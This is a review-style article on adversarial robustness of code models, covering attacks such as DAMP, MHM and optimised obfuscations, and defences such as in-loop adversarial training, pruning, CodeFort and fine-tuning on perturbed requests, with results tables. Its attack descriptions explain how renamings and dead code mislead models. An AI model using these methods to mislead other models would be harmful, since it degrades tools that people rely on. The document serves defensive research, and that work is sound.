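A fixed adversarial set can fail in the same way even if the original search was exact. The two worst renamings are tied, so an exact search might return only one of them, a = 1 and b = −1. Halving the weight on d raises the margin for that renaming from −0.5 to 0.5, but the model still fails when a and b are both 1. In-loop training with an exact search would find that failure at the next step, and halving the weight on s would correct it.

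### Following the gradient to a new name

An attack has to find harmful names among thousands of candidates without trying them all. DAMP, the attack Yefet and colleagues used to rename array to ttypes, ranks the candidates with a gradient.

Much like the integer program, DAMP represents a name as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every entry of the vector, including entries for names that don't appear in the code.

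Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding, added up over its occurrences. The gradient gives this estimate for replacing the old name with name k:

estimated rise in loss = (e_k − e_old)·g

DAMP selects the names with the highest estimates, renames the variable throughout the program and runs the model on the result to check the effect. It can also steer the model towards a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer.

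An alternative is to move the embedding along the gradient and then take the nearest real name. Yefet and colleagues point out that this may not give the best step, since the nearest name can lie in a somewhat different direction from the gradient.

DAMP's estimate treats the loss as a straight line between two names, which may be far apart. This can fail, as in the toy classifier at a = b = 0, where one ReLU is off and the other is exactly at its kink, where standard software sets the gradient to zero. Every candidate name then gets an estimate of zero, although some renamings lower the margin. Starting from a different name, at a = 1 and b = 0, gives a nonzero gradient that correctly points towards b = −1, but the estimate misses the equally bad case at b = 1.

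To reduce such errors, DAMP can try several of the top names and repeat the process from each. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues kept two candidates at each step and took at most two steps. They gave a random search the same number of tries and counted how often each method overturned a prediction that had been correct:

| Model and edit | DAMP | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, one variable renamed | 94.0% | 65.9% |
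| code2vec, one unused variable added | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| GGNN, one variable renamed | 42.0% | 3.8% |
| GNN-FiLM, one variable renamed | 16.5% | 4.4% |

GGNN and GNN-FiLM read programs as graphs and choose which of two to five variables belongs in a gap. They read names character by character, so the random search changed characters rather than picking whole names. Harmful names were so common for code2vec that random choice found one for about two thirds of the programs. Such names were much rarer for the graph networks, and using the gradient instead of random choice made a larger difference there. The benefit of adversarial over random augmentation may therefore vary considerably between models.

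### Defending code2vec

Yefet and colleagues then compared ways to defend code2vec against DAMP. The last two columns give the share of correct predictions that survived an attack aimed at any wrong answer:

| Defence | F1 without an attack | Renaming | Added variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Vocabulary limited to 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 31.1% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
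| In-loop adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Hiding a name that looks out of place | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Hiding all variable names after training | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Hiding all variable names during training too | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |

The in-loop training perturbed every training example with a single step of DAMP and minimised the sum of the losses on the original and perturbed versions. This sum is a reasonable substitute for the worst-case loss. If the search were exact, the sum would be between one and two times the worst-case loss, because the loss on the original can't exceed the maximum.

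Training took about three times as long as usual. This matches a rough count of the work, which is one forward and backward pass for the search and one for learning from each of the two versions. A longer search would have slowed training much more. The dataset contains over 16 million Java methods, so one extra second per method would add about 185 days to each pass through the data if the searches ran one after another.

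Adversarial fine-tuning, in which the model is trained normally and then given one pass over perturbed examples alone, did far worse with similar perturbations. The single pass may explain the weak robustness, and leaving out the original examples may explain the low F1. The comparison favours mixing both kinds of example throughout training, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of searching for perturbations against the model's current weights.

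Hiding out-of-place names looks slightly better than adversarial training and needs no retraining. This filter replaces the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average of the other names and literals, if the distance exceeds a threshold. However, Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could choose harmful names whose embeddings are close to the others, so the 74.4% figure may overstate how well the filter works.

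The table doesn't show clearly how much the defences lower ordinary accuracy. Yefet and colleagues scored every defence only on methods that the original code2vec named correctly, so the original has a perfect F1. Any retrained model would probably get some of these names wrong. A model with no defence and a vocabulary of 100,000 names scored 99.0, so part of the five-point drop for adversarial training may come from retraining, not the defence.

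### Sampling names

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights or to a close imitation of the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use only the probabilities that the model gives to its answers. Their method, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), randomly samples possible renamings and tends to keep those that lower the probability of the correct answer.

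At each step, MHM picks one of the program's identifiers at random and a random replacement that the program doesn't already use. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the correct label before the renaming, and P′ the probability afterwards. MHM accepts the renaming with probability

min(1, (1 − P′)/(1 − P))

If the renaming lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 2, so MHM always accepts it. If the renaming raises the probability to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5, so MHM accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a renaming that raises the probability helps MHM move on from names where no single change would lower it.

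MHM was tested on C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, where a model has to identify which problem a program solves. It misled an LSTM on 71.3% of the programs the LSTM had classified correctly, and ASTNN, a more accurate model that reads syntax trees, on 92.1%. In one example, MHM changed sushu, the Chinese word for "prime number" written in Latin letters, to maxindex.

Requiring altered programs to be valid code can greatly lower an attack's success rate. An attack designed for ordinary text misled the LSTM 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were valid, so it succeeded with valid code only 10.3% of the time.

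For the defence, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial programs from the training data and added them to the roughly 39,000 originals. They then trained new models from scratch and attacked those with MHM:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9% | 94.0% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| ASTNN | 98.2% | 98.1% | 92.1% | 54.7% |

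Zhang and colleagues call this adversarial training, but they mix a fixed set of adversarial programs directly into the training data. Adding about 5% more programs made new attacks substantially less successful with almost no loss of accuracy, although about half of the attacks still succeeded. As they increased the number of adversarial programs from 1,000 to 3,000, robustness tended to improve, but accuracy began to fall beyond a certain point.

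They suggest that the added programs break the link between particular names and labels. A model trained on prime-number programs without the name sushu should rely less on that name. Random names would also weaken the link. The experiment shows that adding a fixed set of programs helps, but it has no comparison with 2,000 randomly renamed programs, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing harmful names.

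Because a new model has different weights, a fixed set of perturbed programs works best if edits that mislead one model also mislead another. The evidence on this is mixed. Yefet and colleagues found no significant sign that adversarial programs transfer between models trained on the same data, for example from GNN-FiLM to GGNN. Yang and colleagues cite later work in which programs perturbed to mislead a small model also misled large language models.

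### Choosing where to edit as well as what to write

An attacker who may change only a few places in a program must also choose which ones. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) search for the places and the new words together. They allow six kinds of edit, including renaming variables, parameters and object fields, inserting print statements and adding dead code.

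For each place i, a variable z_i is 1 if the attacker edits it and 0 otherwise. A one-hot vector u_i selects the new word. If P_i is the one-hot vector for the original word, the edited program has

(1 − z_i)·P_i + z_i·u_i

at that place. All occurrences of a variable change together, and the attacker may edit at most k places, where renaming a variable throughout counts as one. The attack looks for the z and u that raise the model's loss most.

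Like an integer-programming solver, the attack begins by relaxing the problem, so that z_i and the entries of u_i can take any value between 0 and 1. It can then use the gradient to adjust them gradually, as it would adjust pixels. The attack uses the relaxation only to guide its choice of edits, whereas a solver uses it to prove a bound. At the end, Srikant and colleagues treat the fractional values as probabilities and draw actual edits from them.

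They tried two ways to search. Joint optimisation adjusts places and words at the same time, but it can get stuck at a poor solution. Alternating optimisation improves the places with the words fixed, then the words with the places fixed. Each round of alternating optimisation takes about twice as long, but it converged in three rounds, compared with ten for joint optimisation.

The loss also changes abruptly as the choices vary, which makes its gradient a poor guide. Srikant and colleagues therefore average the loss over ten slightly different random versions of the relaxed choices. They call this randomised smoothing, but it only helps the attacker's search and is unrelated to the defence of the same name, which takes a majority vote.

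They tested the attacks on a network that reads Python functions and predicts their names. The baseline, from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, picks places at random and uses the gradient only to choose the words. The table gives the share of correctly predicted words in the function names that each attack changed:

| Attack | One place edited | Up to five places edited |
|---|---|---|
| Random places and words | 0.00% | 0.00% |
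| Random places, optimised words | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint optimisation with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating optimisation with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

The best attack was about 52% more successful than the baseline with one edit and 38% more successful with up to five. Choosing where to edit accounts for only part of this gain. With one edit, alternating optimisation added about three percentage points to the success rate, and smoothing added another seven. Allowing many more edits brought diminishing returns, with the best attack reaching a success rate of about 60% at 20 places.

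The zeros for random edits are surprising, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that random text in a single print statement lowered code2seq's F1 and that random names often misled code2vec. Srikant and colleagues tested only functions whose names the model predicted perfectly, and these probably have larger margins than most. Larger margins might explain a small effect, but they are a less convincing explanation for no effect at all across 2,800 programs.

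The stronger search also produced more robust models when Srikant and colleagues used it for in-loop training. Each row below is a model trained in a different way, and each column is an attack that edits one place:

| Training | Baseline attack | Alternating optimisation | Alternating with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| On the baseline attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
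| On alternating optimisation with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training on the baseline attack reduced the success rate of the strongest attack by about 11 percentage points, and training on the strongest attack reduced it by 16.5. The model trained on the strongest attack also did better against the baseline attack, so its advantage wasn't limited to the attack it was trained on. This supports the view that training works better with a closer approximation to the inner maximum, although the evidence comes from one type of network and edits to a single place. The rates cover only functions that the model named correctly before the attack, so they don't measure whether training reduced its ordinary accuracy.

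## In-loop adversarial training of small code models

Two studies from early 2020 trained code models against many kinds of edit at once, but their results differ on whether in-loop training is enough. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used it to roughly double one function-naming model's score under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) found that it did little for models that predict types, so they combined it with other techniques. The networks in both studies were tiny by current standards, and Bielik and Vechev ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

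### The k-adversary and program sketches

Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe an attacker by the number of edits it may make. A k-adversary applies a sequence of k transformations from a fixed list to a program, and chooses any details they leave open, such as a variable's new name. It picks the program with the highest loss among all those it can produce this way.

Three of their eight transformations rename local variables, parameters or object fields. The other five insert a print statement, add dead code, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, wrap the function in error-handling code, or unroll a loop by one step.

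Most of these fix the form of an edit but not its wording. For example, inserting a print statement adds a line like `print("___")`, where the blank can hold any text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the blanks "holes" and a program that contains them a "sketch". The term "sketch" comes from program synthesis, where a programmer writes an outline and a computer completes it.

Sketches split the inner maximisation into two smaller searches:

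max over sequences q of k transformations [ max over words t for the holes of L(w, q(x) filled with t, y) ]

The outer search chooses the kind of edit. With k = 1 there are only eight kinds, so the attacker can try them all. The inner search chooses words to fill the holes in the edit from a vocabulary of thousands. Because every hole takes a word, the attacker can rank the candidates by gradient, much as DAMP ranks new names for a variable, whether the hole is a renamed parameter, a printed message or a name in dead code.

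### Shortcuts that made training feasible

The PSPACE-hardness theorem rules out a fast exact search in general, and even the approximate search was too slow to run in full at every training step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore simplified the approximate search in several ways, most of which weaken the adversary.

They made all the sketches before training began. This loses nothing, because a sketch doesn't depend on the model's weights, and it saves a lot of time, because changing a program's structure requires software that parses and rewrites code. In Bielik and Vechev's timings, renaming across their whole training set took 0.1 seconds, because they could change the names directly in the arrays of numbers that the network reads. Structural edits took 7 seconds, because they had to turn the arrays back into programs first.

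Training also allowed only one edit per program. With 150,000 training programs, single edits give 1.2 million sketches, while sequences of five edits would give almost five billion.

The search for new words ran only once every one or two epochs (full passes through the training data), so the words in the holes could be up to two epochs out of date. This puts the method between a fixed adversarial set and a fresh search at every step.

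For each batch of programs, the training applied whichever single transformation gave the highest loss for the batch as a whole. This can miss the worst edit for an individual program. Suppose a batch holds two programs with these losses:

| | Renaming a variable | Inserting a print statement |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Program B | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The training renames a variable in both programs, for a total loss of 4.0. Choosing separately for each program would raise the total to 5.5.

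The training loss also combined the perturbed programs with the originals, which had a weight of 0.4. Including the originals moves the objective further from the pure worst case.

Another weakness, which Srikant and colleagues later exploited, was that the adversary picked the place for each edit at random.

### Results for function naming

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models to predict a function's name from its body, using four datasets of Java and Python code. They tested code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree, and seq2seq, a simpler baseline that reads the code as a sequence of tokens. Both generate the name one word at a time.

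The F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct names. If the true name is "get user name" and the model predicts "get name", both predicted words are right but one of the three true words is missing, so F1 is 80 out of 100.

These are the results for seq2seq on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a large public collection of code. The attacker made one edit and used the gradient to choose the words:

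| Training | F1 under attack | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2 | – |
| Random augmentation | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| In-loop, random words | 29.8 | 13.6 |
| In-loop, words chosen by gradient | 32.2 | 16.0 |

The adversary in the third row is only partly random. It fills the holes with random words but still applies the transformation that currently hurts the model most. This version achieved 85% of the full method's gain, whereas random augmentation achieved 29%.

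On this dataset, the kind of edit mattered much more than the exact words, which makes sense if misleading words are common. The random version is also more practical because it doesn't need a backward pass to search for words. But choosing the worst transformation may not explain all of the 8.9-point difference between random augmentation and random in-loop training. The difference could also depend on how often training draws new words and how it weights the edited programs against the originals.

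Some of the improvement is also ordinary progress at naming functions. Bielik (2020), in *Robust Models for Source Code*, a talk that covered both studies, listed these function-naming scores:

| Training | F1 on unaltered code | F1 under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial | 40.6 | 27.5 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training raised the model's score by 7.9 points under attack and by 1.4 points on unaltered code. The perturbed programs probably work partly as extra training data, which discourages the model from memorising names. The other 6.5 points gained under attack reflect a smaller drop in score when the code is edited. The attack still removed about a third of the adversarially trained model's score.

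### Code2seq and longer attacks

Code2seq was the more advanced model, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found it harder to make robust than seq2seq. It also had weaknesses that seq2seq didn't share.

One possible reason is that code2seq represents a program as paths between pairs of leaves in its syntax tree. The leaves are mostly names and constants, and each new leaf creates a path to every existing one. A function with 30 leaves has 435 possible paths. Inserting a statement with four leaves raises the total to 561, so the statement makes up 12% of the leaves but affects 22% of the paths. In seq2seq, the same statement only adds a few tokens.

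Training used single edits, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues also attacked the models with sequences of five. They could not try every sequence, so they sampled ten for each program. Ten random sequences have only about a 10% chance of including one from the most harmful 1%, so the scores probably overstate the models' robustness to five edits.

The final version of the paper, which appeared in 2022 with Jordan Henkel as first author, reports that robust training beat data augmentation in every evaluation. The robust models also did better on code from sources they had not seen in training, which suggests that the training did more than prepare them for eight particular edits. However, they were not clearly better when tested on a different programming language.

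Srikant and colleagues successfully replicated the F1 results, which makes them more reliable than most figures in this area.

### Predicting types

Bielik and Vechev worked on JavaScript and TypeScript, two closely related languages in which programmers often leave out the types of variables. A model has to predict the type of each variable or expression, such as number or string. An editor might run such a model after every change to a file, so predictions that kept changing after harmless edits would be a nuisance.

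In their example, a function takes a parameter called hex, extracts part of it with `hex.substring(1)` and passes that part to `parseInt`, which turns text into a number. The model correctly labels the extracted part as a string. When a user renames hex to color, the model labels color as a number and the extracted part as a boolean, both with a confidence of 0.9. It still labels the result of `parseInt` correctly, but its confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

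The attacker could use any edit that left the correct types unchanged, such as replacing 2 with 7 or "get" with "load", even if it changed what the program did.

### Letting the model abstain

Some types are impossible to infer from the code alone. Bielik and Vechev therefore added an "abstain" label, using an existing technique, and changed the loss to

loss = −log(o·p_correct + p_abstain)

Here p_correct is the probability the model gives to the correct type, p_abstain is the probability it gives to abstaining, and o controls how much a correct answer is worth.

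This works like a bet in which abstaining keeps the stake and a correct answer multiplies it by o. A guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 1/o. With o = 2, the model gains by guessing if it has a 60% chance of being right, but not if it has a 40% chance.

The experiments have nine possible types, and training starts with o = 9. The most likely type always has at least a one-in-nine chance of being correct, so at first the model has no reason to abstain. Training then gradually lowers o to 1, where a guess gains nothing over abstaining and a wrong one still loses. Training can't start at o = 1 because a model could minimise that loss by always abstaining. After training, Bielik and Vechev set a confidence threshold that gives the accuracy they want on the predictions the model makes.

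Abstention makes robustness easier to achieve because the model counts as robust on an example if, after every allowed edit, it either gives the right type or abstains.

### Searching for harmful edits

During adversarial training, Bielik and Vechev tried 20 sets of edits for each prediction, with new sets in every epoch. For each set, they drew a random rate and edited each position in the program with that probability, so some sets changed a few positions and others changed many. This is random sampling that does not use the gradient, although they call it a greedy search.

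Random sampling was chosen because it works for every kind of edit. Gradients can be used to choose a new name, but they are little help in adding an argument to a function call or wrapping an expression in a condition. However, 20 random attempts will usually miss a rare failure. If one set of edits in 1,000 misleads the model, 20 attempts have about a 2% chance of finding it.

### Removing irrelevant parts of the program

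The other technique, which Bielik and Vechev call representation refinement, limits the model's input. `parseInt` returns a number whatever its arguments are called, so the model needs only `parseInt(_, _)` to predict that type. If the arguments are hidden, renaming one of them, such as `hex`, can't change the prediction.

They applied this to graph neural networks, which represent a program as nodes joined by edges. Information passes only along the edges, so a node's contents can't affect a prediction if no path leads from that node to the place where the model makes the prediction. This guarantee is stronger than any an attack can give, because it also holds for untried names.

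To decide which edges to keep, the method first scores how much each node influenced a prediction. It then solves an integer linear program in which each important node sends out flow in proportion to its score, and all the flow must reach the node whose type the model predicts. The solver assigns a capacity to each kind of edge so that the total capacity is as small as possible. The method then removes any kind of edge with a capacity of zero.

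In the example, the model predicts the type of node 1, and the only other important node is node 6, with a score of 0.7. The solver must send 70 units from node 6 to node 1. It keeps the two kinds of edge required for this and drops the rest, which removes an entire branch of the tree. It also keeps one unnecessary edge, because edges of the same kind must be kept or dropped together so that the resulting rule can be applied to new programs.

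The method alternates between adversarial training and pruning until the graph stops shrinking. It then writes the model's confident predictions into the program and trains another model on the remaining cases. For instance, if the first model predicts that `parseInt` returns a number, the second can use that prediction to infer that a variable holding the result is also a number.

### How much each technique helped

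Bielik and Vechev tested five kinds of network. In this table, robustness is the share of all predictions that stayed correct through every edit they tried, so it can't be higher than accuracy:

| Network | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robustness | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 44.9% | 87.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 52.4% | 87.1% | 55.1% |
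| GCN | 82.6% | 49.1% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| GNT | 89.3% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| GGNN | 86.7% | 52.1% | 86.1% | 57.9% |

DeepTyper is an earlier type-prediction model built mostly from LSTMs, and the last three are graph networks. Adversarial training alone raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 percentage points. The GCN and DeepTyper gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. Accuracy fell slightly for every network, whereas it rose in function naming.

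The full method did better. With a final model that had to answer every remaining case, GGNN reached 67.0% robustness, about 15 points above ordinary training, and its accuracy rose to 87.7%. GNT, a graph version of the transformer, reached 62.3% robustness and 86.6% accuracy.

In the eth-sri code repository for *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, the best model, a GGNN, predicted 22,033 of 25,120 types correctly, and 16,819 of those predictions withstood every edit. That is 76% of its correct predictions, compared with about 67% after adversarial training alone and 60% after ordinary training. The improvement required training a full chain of models, which took several hours, while an LSTM trained in about two minutes.

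When allowed to abstain, GNT was 99.93% accurate on the types it predicted, and its robustness was 99.98%. However, it predicted only about 29% of the types, and a model that always abstained would score 100% on robustness. A better measure of usefulness is how often the model makes a correct prediction and keeps it under adversarial changes to the program. GNT did so for 90% of the types it predicted correctly, or roughly 26% of all types.

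The first version of the paper tested the techniques in combination, using a graph transformer that made predictions only when it was very confident:

| Techniques | Types predicted correctly | Share of these that stayed correct after every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 2.5% | 14.4% |
| Abstention and adversarial training | 2.0% | 28.9% |
| Full method | 24.1% | 95.9% |

Most of the improvement appears in the last row, which adds both pruning and the chain of models. Bielik and Vechev report that a single model predicted only about 18% of the types, so the chain accounts for some of the higher coverage. Pruning is the more likely cause of the jump in stability, because it removes places where an edit can do harm.

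Training the graph transformer on a dataset about ten times larger raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 93.4%, but its robustness stayed at about 54%. With adversarial training, robustness rose only to 56.9%.

### Whether adversarial training is insufficient

Bielik and Vechev conclude that adversarial training alone can't make models of code robust. They argue that most models read the whole program, which may be hundreds of lines long, so an edit anywhere can affect every prediction. Renaming an identifier also disturbs the network much more than slightly changing a pixel does. The number of possible edits is practically unlimited, so training can cover only a small fraction of them.

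This is a good argument for pruning, but Bielik and Vechev's experiments don't show that adversarial training has to fail, because their search during training was weak. At test time they tried 1,300 sets of edits for each prediction. If one set in 1,000 triggered a failure, that search had a 73% chance of finding it, compared with 2% for a single round of training. Srikant and colleagues found that a stronger search during training produced a more robust model, and the same might be true here. Bielik and Vechev describe gradient-guided search as compatible with their method, but they used random sampling.

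A robustness score can also depend heavily on the strength of the attack used to measure it. The first version of the paper tested each prediction against 230 sets of edits and reported 83.8% robustness for the full method with a graph transformer. The final version used 1,300 sets and reported 62.3% for that type of network. With ordinary training, the score fell much less, from 54.9% to 47.4%. The final version also allowed more kinds of edit and may have differed in other ways, so the larger number of attempts can't explain the whole change. Still, 67.0% is probably also somewhat too high.

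Pruning could remove this uncertainty for some predictions. Bielik and Vechev point out that the code left after pruning is sometimes small enough to check every valid renaming from a finite list. They suggest interval bound propagation for other cases, but describe applying it to realistic networks as an open problem.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies measured such different things that their results don't really conflict:

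| | Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Bielik and Vechev |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Naming a function | Predicting the type of each expression |
| Training programs | 150,000 | 1,000, with about 140,000 predictions |
| Search during training | Worst of eight transformations, with words chosen by gradient | 20 random sets of edits |
| Attack in the main test | One edit | 1,300 sets, each with any number of edits |
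| Score | Average F1 after the attack | Share of answers that withstood every attempt |

Bielik and Vechev use a much stricter test, in which one successful attempt in 1,300 counts as a complete failure. A model can therefore become considerably harder to mislead without its score changing much. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an F1 score, which gives credit for partial improvement, and their attacker is limited to one edit in a random place, which leaves more of the program intact. Their gains would probably look smaller under Bielik and Vechev's test.

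The tasks also differ in how much of the program they need. The type of a `parseInt` call depends on a few nearby tokens, so a model can ignore almost everything else. Srikant and colleagues object that the method is hard to extend to naming a function, which requires reasoning over the whole program. Pruning would have less to remove in that task, and hiding variable names would discard some of the best evidence for the function's name. Srikant and colleagues also consider the method's set of transformations small.

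The technique also depends on the type of network. Bielik and Vechev could prune edges from graph networks because the edges determine where information can travel, but their method doesn't support recurrent networks. A standard transformer has no such edges to remove, since its attention can connect any two tokens that its mask allows.

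## Training large code models on perturbed programs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for code generators with billions of parameters, because each step of the search for harmful edits runs the model again. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with CodeGen, a family of models that complete Python code, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They left adversarial training out of their experiments because they estimated that one attack method would need at least 4,096 model runs per training example.

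### Where the figure of 4,096 comes from

The estimate is for CodeAttack, which looks for the tokens that most affect a model's answer and then tries substitutes for them. Finding those tokens requires repeated queries, so an input of n tokens takes on the order of n model runs at best, or about n·l if CodeAttack also has to try l substitutes for every token. Code generators typically read up to 4,096 tokens at once, which gives the minimum of 4,096 runs for a full-length input.

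An ordinary training step runs the model forwards and then backwards, which takes about as long as three forward runs. Attacking every example would therefore make training more than a thousand times slower, and attacking only a quarter of them would still make it about 340 times slower.

However, the figure depends heavily on the attack. CodeAttack uses only a model's outputs, which suits an attacker who can't see the weights. Developers have the weights, so they can use gradient-based attacks such as DAMP. Training code2vec on DAMP attacks generated during training took only about three times as long as ordinary training.

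Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, compared the two approaches on a search task. CodeAttack needed 10.8 million calls to a commercial model to attack 1,000 programs. Their gradient-guided attack, using a model with 110 million parameters, took 47 minutes on one graphics processor to attack the same number of programs. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it took about 4.3 seconds per program.

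At that speed, attacking a quarter of the 1.28 million examples used to train the largest CodeGen model would take 16 days on one processor, or about four hours on a hundred. The attack would actually take several times longer, because that model is four times larger and its inputs are probably longer. The estimate in *CodeFort* therefore rules out training with CodeAttack, but not adversarial training in general.

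### What CodeFort did instead

Zhang and colleagues used random augmentation, altering a quarter of the training files with up to two random edits from ReCode, a benchmark for code generators. ReCode changes function names, docstrings (written descriptions inside functions), the code's layout, and the code itself.

Zhang and colleagues call an edit context-sensitive if it changes the correct completion, as renaming a variable does. Context-free edits, such as a typo in a docstring, leave the correct completion unchanged.

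A code generator learns by predicting each token of a file, so training it on files with context-free edits, such as typos and dead code, also teaches it to write them. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the inserted tokens out of the loss, so the model still received them as input but wasn't trained to produce them.

They also trained the model to make similar predictions for the original and altered files, by adding this term to the loss:

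sum over unchanged tokens i of KL( p(next token | altered text before i) ‖ p(next token | original text before i) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The technique is called adversarial logit pairing, although the edits here are random rather than chosen adversarially. A variant hides 10% of variable and function names from the model's attention so that the model relies on them less.

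The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the four types of edit. The last column uses the worst result from ten random versions of each edit:

| Model size | Training | Unaltered prompts | Altered prompts, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Ordinary | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| 350 million | Random augmentation | 24.1% | 10.6% |
| 350 million | Full method | 24.7% | 12.5% |
| 2 billion | Ordinary | 39.6% | 16.7% |
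| 2 billion | Random augmentation | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 billion | Full method | 38.3% | 23.2% |
| 6 billion | Ordinary | 47.3% | 20.2% |
| 6 billion | Random augmentation | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| 6 billion | Full method | 45.5% | 29.6% |

Random augmentation alone produced 84% of the improvement for the largest model and 96% for the mid-sized one. The additional techniques helped the smallest model most. The two larger models lost one to two percentage points on unaltered prompts.

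### Large gains on dead code, small ones on refactoring

These averages hide a very uneven result. For the largest model, almost all the improvement on edits to the code came from dead code:

| Edit | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Inserting dead code | 3.3% | 38.9% | 41.2% |
| Inserting blank lines | 39.7% | 46.2% | 48.6% |
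| Converting `for` loops to `while` loops | 50.4% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| Swapping operands | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.6% |
| Renaming variables by the most harmful method | 37.1% | 37.1% | 36.0% |

In one example, a half-written function has just checked that all the numbers in a list are different, so its next line should return `True`. ReCode inserted a dead block under `if False` that also returned `True` but could never run. The ordinarily trained model continued with `return False`, as if the dead block had already handled the successful case. The model trained with the full method wrote `return True`.

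Converting loops and swapping operands did little harm to begin with, so training had little room to help. Its effect was also inconsistent across model sizes. With the full method, the score on converted loops rose by 2.1 points for the smallest model, fell by 1.9 for the middle one and rose by 0.5 for the largest. The changes for the two smaller models were close to their changes on unaltered prompts, so the training probably had almost no effect specific to loop conversion.

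Renaming lowered the largest model's score by 17 points, and training on renamed programs recovered none of them. This may be because ordinary code already contains a huge variety of names, so random renaming adds little new, whereas blocks under `if False` are rare. The dead code in the test also came from the same generator as the dead code in training, so the model may have learned to recognise the generator's patterns rather than to reason about code that never runs.

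### Changing the request or changing the code

*CodeFort* also combines edits to code with edits to docstrings, the English text that describes the code. For the largest model, the full method raised the worst-case score from 2.6% to 27.7% for edits to code, but only from 20.2% to 23.1% for edits to docstrings, a difference that a single combined score would obscure.

Researchers can use tests to compare a transformed program with the original, but they have no comparable test for whether a reworded request still has the same meaning. In one *CodeFort* example, replacing words with synonyms turned a request for tuples that "have" a property into one for tuples that "induce" it.

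A similar problem occurs in Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. In one example, the original request is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The altered request is to check that any two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold, which could easily mean every pair. A model that follows this reasonable interpretation fails the tests.

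### Fine-tuning on perturbed requests

Liu and colleagues altered the written requests but not the code. They used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, one of them at two numerical precisions, which made six set-ups. For each set-up, they fine-tuned one copy on 30,087 unaltered pairs of requests and answers and 32 copies on altered versions of the data, for a total of 198 fine-tuned models.

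The alterations were random and were made at three levels. Character-level changes added typos, swapped letters or changed their case. Word-level changes inserted synonyms, replaced words with synonyms or changed word endings. Sentence-level changes altered the tense or translated the request into another language and back.

They measured robustness by relative degradation, the share of a model's original score that it loses on altered requests. A model that solves 40% of problems normally and 30% after the requests change has a relative degradation of 25%. These are the average results on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, with all three levels of alteration mixed:

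| Training | Unaltered requests | Altered requests | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered requests | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered requests | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it taught the models to follow written instructions, which they had not specifically learned to do before. Altering the training requests raised the score on altered requests by only half a percentage point and lowered the score on unaltered ones by one point.

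Relative degradation overstates the benefit of this trade, because it also falls when a model gets worse at unaltered requests. Based on the average scores, nearly two thirds of the reduction between the last two rows comes from the lower score on unaltered requests. In the extreme case of StarCoderBase-1B, fine-tuning on altered requests lowered the score from 21.3% to 20.2% on unaltered requests and from 17.9% to 17.7% on altered ones. Its relative degradation still improved from 16.0% to 12.4%.

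After fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B at full precision scored 3.9 points higher on altered requests, while DeepSeek-Coder scored 2.8 points lower and became less robust by both measures. DeepSeek-Coder was the strongest model before fine-tuning, so the benefit may be smaller for models that already cope well.

Training on character-level or mixed alterations reduced relative degradation most reliably, followed by training on word-level alterations. Sentence-level alterations had no statistically significant effect.

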